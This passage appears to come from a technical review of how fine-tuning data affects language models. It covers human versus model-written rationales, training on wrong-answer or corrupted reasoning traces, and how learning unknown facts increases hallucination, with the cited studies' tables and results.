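| Training text | Average tokens | Single attempt | Majority vote |
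|---|---|---|---|
| Human, detailed thoughts | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, labelled stages | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, special cases added | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Final human version, edited by a model | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same, with examples for the editor | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| QwQ's traces | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

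The three rounds of revision did not help. With 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the student scored 5.4% on single attempts, about the same as after training on the human text.

The editing model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the student trained to follow instructions. In the better case, its edits raised single-attempt accuracy from 4.5% to 10.0%, still below the 12.3% from training on 2,499 of that model's own ordinary solutions. Du and colleagues think the editing helped by making the structure more consistent. Several volunteers had written the human set, each in a different style, and such a mix may be hard to learn from only 50 examples. The majority-vote results are compatible with this explanation. Training on the first human version gave about the same majority-vote accuracy as training on the 2,499 ordinary solutions, but fewer than half as many single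 attempts succeeded, so the student may have retained much of its ability but used it less reliably.

The student trained on only 50 problems, going through them 50 times. The student's size also mattered, since the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 did not benefit even from QwQ's traces. QwQ belongs to the same model family as the student, so its traces could have had the advantage of being more familiar to the student, as well as an advantage in reasoning. Du and colleagues did not report perplexities that would help separate these two advantages.

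### Length, missing steps and visible exploration

Generated rationales are often longer than human ones, but length alone does not explain their advantage. In Ren and colleagues' algebra experiment, human solutions averaged 162 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 327. When they asked GPT-4 for more detailed step-by-step solutions, the average rose to 452 tokens, and the accuracy of Mistral trained on them fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. In another test, GPT-4 corrected Mistral's own drafts with as few changes as possible. Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra after training on these corrected drafts, which were shorter on average than GPT-4's own solutions. The better of Du and colleagues' edited versions was less than half as long as the original human text.

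Human-written solutions may be less effective for fine-tuning partly because they skip steps. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 add detail to the human GSM8K solutions while imitating their style. Fine-tuning on the expanded solutions instead of the originals raised Mistral's accuracy from 43.4% to 50.6%, still well below the 59.7% it reached with GPT-4's own, shorter solutions. On algebra, adding detail in the same way raised accuracy by less than two points.

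Generated traces may also help because they show exploration as it happens, including failed attempts and checks. The phrases that signal exploration seem to matter little. When Du and colleagues removed the ten most common ones, such as "but wait", from QwQ's traces, accuracy fell from 19.3% to 18.7%. Having an ordinary model insert reflection and self-checks into finished solutions did not help. The human versions had a similar weakness, because someone who rewrites a solution as a search already knows which attempts will fail.

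In *REL*, Simonds and Lau (2024) recorded how a person works towards a solution, with one of them solving AIME problems aloud while software transcribed the speech. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded the transcripts, adding brainstorming and checks, and people edited the results. The researchers kept calculation errors to a minimum because the trained model had imitated them in early tests. After training on 100 of these solutions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 6.7% to 18.9%. When it was trained on the official solutions instead, its accuracy was between 4% and 6%, even with up to 1,000 examples.

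If the test consisted of three runs of 30 problems, as Simonds and Lau describe, the model improved from 6 to 17 correct answers in 90 attempts. The spoken solutions also differed from the official ones in ways other than exploration. Models, including the student itself, had written much of the final text, and a single person had supplied the original reasoning. Familiarity or consistency could therefore also explain the result. Still, it shows that a person's reasoning can be the starting point for effective training data. When Simonds and Lau prompted models to produce similar solutions without the human material, the models produced mostly superficial reflection.

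### Evidence against familiarity

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* that text more familiar to the student, as measured by lower training loss, does not always make better training data. For each of about 500,000 mathematics problems, they generated correct solutions with both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's text and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, but all four students did better after training on gpt-oss's solutions.

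| Student | Average on five benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 data | Average, gpt-oss data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide which ones the student finds hard to predict. Suppose a rationale has 100 tokens that mark a change of direction in the reasoning, each with a loss of 1.6, and 400 routine tokens, each with a loss of 0.05. The average loss is 0.36. Adding another 500 routine tokens lowers it to 0.205, although the first 100 tokens are just as hard to predict. Li and colleagues found this dilution in DeepSeek-R1's data. After training, the average loss on a selection of key reasoning words was 1.5 on DeepSeek-R1's data and 1.8 on gpt-oss's, a much smaller difference than in the overall loss.

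The two teachers also reasoned differently. A model that classified their steps labelled 33% of DeepSeek-R1's as new proposals and 62% as deductions, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 often proposed one idea after another without pursuing any of them, and models trained on its solutions did the same. Removing the half of its solutions with the most branching raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while keeping only that half lowered it to 56.2%. Shorter text does not explain the gain, since removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the average to 54.5%.

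Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, compared the same two families of teacher and found little difference in accuracy. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which could hide differences in reliability. One of their students, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces. When it was trained on more of them, its loss started very low and hardly changed, so familiarity can also mean that the student has little left to learn from a text.

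Ren's own group has found cases where perplexity favours the wrong data. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) reports that Llama 3 reached 56.0% on MATH when fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions with a perplexity of 1.88, but only 49.5% when fine-tuned on Claude's direct solutions, which had a lower perplexity of 1.84. The researchers proposed putting one of the student model's own answers to another question in the prompt before measuring perplexity, so that the score depends more on similarity to the student's style. This corrected the choice in all three of their examples. Across all tasks, however, choosing data this way gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, only 0.7 points above always using Claude's direct answers.

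Other recent work still supports the familiarity explanation. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that models learned more from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Familiarity has predicted results best when researchers changed the wording but kept the content. When two teachers reason differently, a lower average loss on one teacher's traces is not a reliable reason to choose that teacher.

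### Human authorship or the form of writing

These results are evidence mainly against the form of the human-written rationales, rather than the reasoning in them. Most of the human texts were brief solutions or explanations for human readers, whereas the generated text came from models trained to explain their work. Student models learned more from human solutions after a model had reworded them, even when the student did the rewording itself. If the human reasoning had been the problem, rewording it should not have helped so much.

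It is less clear whether people could write equally good training text unaided. Du and colleagues' volunteers wrote four versions, none of which was as good, and models helped write Simonds and Lau's more successful solutions. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would have people record their reasoning in one consistent style as they worked, and compare it with generated text of similar length, correctness and perplexity.

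These experiments scored only final answers or, for programs, test results, so they also would not have shown whether human solutions taught sounder reasoning without raising accuracy.

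## Experiments that vary whether the rationales are correct

A fair test of correctness needs rationales from a single teacher, because rationales from different authors also differ in wording. In most such experiments, students trained on rationales with wrong final answers did nearly as well as those trained on rationales with right answers, and sometimes better. Students did much worse when researchers broke the connections between the steps in the rationales.

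### Sorting one teacher's rationales by final answer

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 random questions from a large set of mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer each one 16 times. Of the 48,000 rationales, 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of four student models on each set. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

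| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

When a second series of runs with a different loss is included, students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on right answers, and kept 94.7% of the improvement. The two groups differed by about one point on average on tests of science, general knowledge and programming. The results were similar when Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher, when Qwen3-4B wrote long exploratory traces, and when the training questions came from science.

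The wrong-answer set contains more rationales for hard questions, because a question that the teacher solves in 15 of 16 attempts adds 15 rationales to the right-answer set and one to the wrong-answer set. The wrong-answer set is also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm done by the errors.

Yu and colleagues think that this kind of fine-tuning mostly teaches a way of working, such as dividing a problem into parts and completing a derivation, and that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. Their results on MATH fit this account, because the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Before training, it solved 36.1% of the problems in an average attempt and 88.2% in at least one of 16 attempts. After training on either set, the figures were 76.4% and 93.7%.

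The researchers also tested students on the training questions. A student that had memorised wrong answers should have become worse at these questions, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong answers and to 36.4% after training on right ones. Wrong rationales for the same question may also have reached different answers, which would leave no single wrong answer to memorise.

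Another test used only problems that the student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, 444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The researchers sampled enough rationales for these problems to match the size of the earlier training sets. Students improved about as much as they did after training on the 3,000 random questions, so learning the answers to new problems cannot account for much of the gain. The result also suggests that question difficulty matters little in this setting, which makes the mismatch between the right-answer and wrong-answer sets less worrying.

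### When right answers are scarce

A developer with few right-answer rationales might do better to train on wrong-answer ones too. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 right-answer rationales, and the model scored 20.4% on the five benchmarks. Adding five wrong-answer rationales for every right-answer one raised the score to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer rationales grew.

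The larger set had 3,072 rationales, and the student went through each set 15 times. At the study's usual batch size of 128, the model was updated 360 times on the larger set and 60 times on the smaller one, so some of the six-point gain may come from longer training. The experiment still shows that the extra rationales did more good than harm, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to discard them.

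The second loss offers a way to check whether surprising errors do special damage. The standard loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, while the alternative is simply $-p$. Their gradients differ by a factor of $1/p$:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

For a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.02, the standard loss produces a gradient 50 times as large as the alternative loss does. If wrong steps mainly did harm through such tokens, the alternative loss should have reduced the gap between the two kinds of training data. The average gap across the four students was only slightly smaller, at 0.8 points with the alternative and 1.0 with the standard loss. The alternative also did much worse on long traces, which contain many turns that are hard for a student to predict. After training on traces that averaged about 9,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4%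 with the standard loss and 17.0% with the alternative.

### Wrong answers and performance outside mathematics

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that rationales with wrong answers could be much better training data than those with right answers for subjects not in the training set. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset and built equal sets of rationales with right and wrong answers. The general tests in the table are MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which have multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

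| Student | Mathematics: right | Mathematics: wrong | General: right | General: wrong | General: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

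Results in mathematics were mixed, but students trained on wrong answers scored 11.97 points higher on average on the general tests. They also scored 4.11 points higher on two further tests, of planning and medical knowledge. Training on both kinds of rationale did about as well on the general tests as training on wrong answers alone, so the results are no reason to discard the right answers.

Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage of the wrong-answer set to its variety. Correct solutions tend to follow a few patterns that a student model fits quickly, while solutions can be wrong in many ways. The loss fell more slowly on the wrong-answer set, and the students trained on it gave more varied outputs. The researchers think the variety kept students from overfitting to shortcuts that only work in mathematics.

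There is reason to doubt that the errors themselves caused the gap in Tian and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics scored 32.7% on MMLU-Pro with right answers and 53.7% with wrong ones. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and it scored 50.6% on the same test with right answers and 48.7% with wrong ones. The two studies roughly agree on the wrong-answer score, so the unusual result is Tian and colleagues' low right-answer score. The form of the answers could be part of the explanation. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so failing to present answers in the expected form can greatly lower a model's score.

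It is also unclear how many of the wrong answers came from bad mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong rationales by type of error and put 2,599 under "Evaluation System", 195 under logic and 27 under calculation. Judging by its name, the largest category seems to cover problems with scoring the answer rather than faulty reasoning. That would fit the audit in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, which removed many problems from OpenMathReasoning because their reference answers were hard to compare automatically.

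Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with training questions from MMLU, where Gemini labelled almost half the wrong rationales as logical errors. Outside the training subject, wrong answers then had a much smaller advantage over right ones, at 1.98 points in mathematics and 1.35 on planning and medical knowledge, and some students did better with right answers. On the general tests, which were now close to the training questions, all four Qwen students did better with right answers, by 2.3 to 5.0 points.

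### Does verification improve a large dataset?

In practice, a developer chooses between a verified dataset and an unverified one that mixes right and wrong answers. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the team's first large dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions in mathematics, code and science. The verified version excluded rationales whose answers failed a check or whose programs failed their tests.

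| Student size | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5% | 62.1% |

Verification lowered the smaller student's average score by about three points and raised the larger one's by about two. Both changes are larger than the reported uncertainty in the test scores, but a single comparison at each size doesn't establish that size caused the opposite results. Wrong answers in the training data may harm a larger student more because it makes fewer mistakes of its own. Verification also tends to remove rationales for hard questions, and those rationales may have helped the smaller student despite their errors.

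For a later version of the dataset, Guha and colleagues controlled the number of examples. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied a filter and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of those that remained. The student averaged 41.6% across eight benchmarks when the 31,600 were chosen at random, 40.0% when a GPT model verified the answers, and 41.9% when it was trained on all 63,200. In code and science, some filters beat random selection, but none was clearly better than keeping everything. The researchers therefore dropped answer filtering from their recipe. Changing the mathematics teacher from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B made more difference, raising the average from 41.6% to 44.2%.

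The quality of the check matters too. Guha and colleagues filtered Python programs using tests written by GPT-4o mini, and trained students on 16,000 examples with or without this filter. Students trained on the unfiltered set did better on all three programming benchmarks, scoring 38.5% against 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, for example. In mathematics, removing proof questions, which an answer check handles poorly, lowered the student's average score across subjects from 41.9% to 39.4%. These results are evidence against the filters tested here, but not necessarily against a perfect filter, because an imperfect one also removes some good rationales.

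### Local errors and broken structure

The experiments so far used errors that occurred naturally. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, introduced errors deliberately. They took 4,618 long traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ-32B, altered them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained it on an equal number of the teacher's traces with wrong answers. The table gives averages across four mathematics benchmarks.

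| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2% |
| Unaltered, right answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
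| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The figure for no training is the average of the paper's four scores, which the paper misprints as 56.7%. Two of the benchmarks are small, so differences of a few points mean little. Most of the 3.2-point gap between the students trained on right and wrong answers comes from the AIME, where the student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer of the 30 problems.

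Changing the order of the steps did much more harm than changing their content. Each trace ended with an intact, correct write-up of the solution, even when every step was out of order. The student trained on these traces learned to write individual steps that looked sensible, but more than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems introduced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

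Replacing 70% of digits at random may have done little harm because the correct digit was still the most common one, not because arithmetic is irrelevant. When Li and colleagues did this, the correct digit remained in 30% of cases and came up again by chance in another 7%, while each of the nine wrong digits appeared in only 7%. A student that learned these proportions would still find the correct digit by far the most probable, at 37%. Once every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 10%, and the student can't learn from them which digit is correct.

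Because a teacher model's systematic errors don't cancel out as random errors partly do, a student model's tolerance for random digits in the rationales is a poor guide to how systematic errors would affect it.

Guha and colleagues found an even larger effect when they removed self-reflection from 12,000 traces. The student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Their procedure shortened the traces from an average of 11,593 tokens to 328, so it removed most of the reasoning along with the reflection. Removing phrases such as "wait" had a small effect in the table, but it also removed far less text.

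### Traces that a program can check

None of these studies checked whether students wrote valid rationales after training. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, checked this using iGSM, a program that generates artificial word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. A salt marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees. Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

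The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check a trace step by step. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, rather than fine-tuning models that could already do some mathematics. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the harder test problems needed 20 to 23. The researchers used valid traces and two kinds of damaged traces. Swapped traces belonged to a different problem. In shuffled traces, the opening sentences became one block of randomly ordered tokens, and the rest stayed intact.

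| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

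The model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although every trace it wrote was about some other problem. Most of the familiar problems were short, and accuracy dropped from nearly perfect on problems with up to four operations to 30% on those with eleven. On the harder test problems, accuracy fell to chance level, which is about 15% because zero is the right answer that often.

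In the bottom row, a model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%, compared with 82% for the model trained on swapped traces, so the swapped traces slightly hurt performance. The model trained on them had evidently learned to write an irrelevant trace and then solve short problems directly from the question. A good score after training on irrelevant traces can therefore show that a task doesn't require written reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether the reasoning should be correct when a task does require it.

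Lightly shuffled traces, by contrast, did help. With the first 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace, though none of its traces passed the check. The shuffled block still contained the names and values from the missing steps, and the later steps were intact, so the model could apparently use information that a reader would find unintelligible. With heavier shuffling, the model eventually did worse than it did without a trace.

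Training on valid traces did not guarantee valid traces on unfamiliar problems. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) with 23. Some of these answers will have been correct by luck. About half of the 750 invalid traces were well-formed and had no arithmetic errors, so checking only the sums would not have caught them. They used quantities that the step did not depend on or, in a few cases, introduced made-up ones.

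Students also copied features of the training traces that were unrelated to validity. A model trained on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, left out all the unnecessary quantities in only 40% of its own traces for problems with 15 operations. After ordinary training, the figure was 99.9%.

### Question answering with deliberately wrong evidence

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test by fine-tuning existing models to answer questions about supplied text. Each rationale had two parts: a classification of the question and the fact that answered it. In the wrong version, both parts were wrong but the final answer was always right, so a filter that checks only final answers would keep all of these rationales.

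A small Llama model trained on wrong rationales was asked where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct answer was the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but still gave the correct answer.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct rationales | Wrong rationales |
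|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct rationales produced better answers than training on wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons. However, training on answers alone beat training on correct rationales in five of the seven, so even correct rationales were usually not much use. As with swapped traces in iGSM, a wrong rationale should do little harm to a student that can find the answer without it.

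Training on wrong rationales harmed the students' own rationales much more than their answers. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B's rationales classified 47% of questions correctly after training on correct rationales and 20% after training on wrong ones, and they cited the right fact 79% and 57% of the time. Yet its answers were 11 points more accurate after training on the wrong rationales. The harm to rationales was not completely consistent, because on MARCO the students trained on wrong rationales found the relevant passage more often.

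Rationales that help a student model may be hard for people to follow. In Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, three of four student models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's traces, ahead of summaries and explanations of those traces and of short correct rationales produced by rules. A hundred people, in groups of 25, each rated one type of text. On a five-point scale for how well the text helped them understand the answer, R1's traces scored about 3.3 and the short correct rationales about 4.9. These ratings measure readability, not correctness. R1's traces were also much longer, which could have helped the student models regardless of how people rated the traces.

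### Why the results are compatible

A wrong final answer usually says little about most of the steps before it. Yu and colleagues give the example of the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

in which each numerator cancels the next denominator and leaves 2008/4 = 502. In one of the wrong rationales, the teacher recognised the pattern, wrote out the factors and cancelled them properly, but numbered the terms from 2 instead of 1 and got 503/2. A student trained on this text would see the right method and one bad index. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong rationales were of this kind, and that their conclusion applies to local mistakes rather than a complete breakdown of reasoning. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, likewise report that wrong-answer rationales for GSM8K remained useful when they preserved valid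 intermediate reasoning.

The right-answer sets probably contain many errors too, judging by the errors the ProcessBench experts found in such solutions. Sorting by final answer therefore compares mostly sound rationales with somewhat less sound ones, so a small difference in accuracy is unsurprising. The 97.7% figure doesn't show how useful wholly incorrect reasoning is. When Chandra and colleagues made every step wrong, their student model did worse than with no training.

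Shuffling or substituting steps does more damage than an ordinary slip because it separates steps from the earlier results they depend on. If a rationale contains the slip 6 × 7 = 43 and then 43 + 5 = 48, the student can still learn that the second calculation uses the result of the first. If the two steps change places, or the second comes from a different problem, the text no longer shows how to carry a result forward. The light shuffling in iGSM was an exception, probably because the necessary values were still there and the final steps still in order.

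"Structure matters more than content" is therefore a reasonable summary of Li and colleagues' results, but not a general rule that facts are unimportant. Their student model had 32 billion parameters and could already do most of the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues' students could also solve many of the test problems on some attempts before training. A student with less prior knowledge would be less able to correct the teacher's mistakes, and the total collapse with random digits shows that students can tolerate only a limited amount of bad content.

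None of the natural-error experiments varied one type of mistake at a time. Arithmetic slips, invented theorems and plans to count the wrong thing all went into the same wrong-answer set, so the small average effect does not show that each type is harmless. Yu and colleagues say future work should separate the types of mistake.

Nearly all of these studies also scored only final answers, and most trained their students on mathematics. The iGSM and question-answering experiments are the exceptions that examined the students' rationales, and both found invalid reasoning behind correct answers. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* found accuracy improving while reasoning got worse. Errors in mathematical rationales may do unusually little harm because a student can often recompute a wrong result from the numbers in the question. A student can't work out Buddy Rich's birthplace this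 way if the training text gives the wrong city.

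## Experiments that train models on facts they do not know

Fine-tuning could lead a student model to produce false statements even if the training data named the right city and contained no other errors. If the model never learned where Buddy Rich was born, it has no basis for writing "New York", but training on the true sentence still makes those words more probable. The model may then learn to name a birthplace whenever a question asks for one, whether or not it has learned the fact. The training may also disturb what it had already learned about other people.

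### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers had suspected for several years that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know encourages hallucination before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions. To find out which facts the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 randomly sampled answers, giving 170 answers per question.

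The table shows how they sorted the facts into categories. For each category, the last two columns give accuracy on the same test set after training only on facts from that category.

| Category | Rule | Example | Accuracy at the best point in training | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 40.5% | 40.0% |
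| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Every training set had 6,142 questions, which shared no people, places or other entities with the test questions. The model therefore had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and treat lower test accuracy as a sign of more hallucinations.

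Unknown facts reduced accuracy mostly late in training, because the model learned them much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy when training stopped there. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts, and accuracy was much lower. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

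Across the mixed training sets, a linear equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training, where the coefficients of $K$ and $U$ were 3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

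The model was most accurate after training on "maybe known" facts, rather than on facts it knew perfectly, mainly because it became more reliable on other facts it only sometimes recalled. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best point in training, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the original answers, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

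### Interference between similar facts

This experiment used one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated it with three open models and looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before training. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

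| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Both kinds, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both kinds, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy on facts it had known less firmly fell more, from about 64% to 43%.

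Self-distillation reduced the 15-point fall to about 2. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts alone and froze a copy of it. They then trained on both kinds of fact with an extra term in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{current}})$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The model can still learn a new answer but has to leave the probabilities of rival answers roughly as they were. In a related test, applying the penalty to only the 76 tokens that the frozen copy rated most probable worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves helped much less.

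The attention-only method instead stops the model from learning new facts. Attention layers pass information between positions in a text, while the feed-forward layers between them seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. According to an appendix, training all the attention parameters was not restrictive enough for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so the researchers had to train only one of the several sets of weights within those layers.

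Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To compare them, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

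The model completely learned both the invented places with realistic names and those with identifiers for names. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were identifiers. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with random ones. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the intermediate ones, and 2.1 for identifiers. If the cause were limited capacity or a general habit of answering, the loss should have been similar for every type of name.

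A simple model of memory shows how the interference could work. Suppose the model learns that a new place has the answer $a$. The score of any answer $y$ for an old place then changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, each $u$ is the direction in the network that produces an answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The first product determines which answers become more likely. The second measures how similar the internal representations of the two names are, which determines how much of the change carries over to the old place. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar representations.

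This account predicts the order of the results but not their size. In the network's last layer, the average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for identifiers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The theory adds up squared similarities, so a million identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 realistic names (a total of about 200,000 against 5,000). They did less damage, so this similarity cannot be exactly the overlap that determines the damage.

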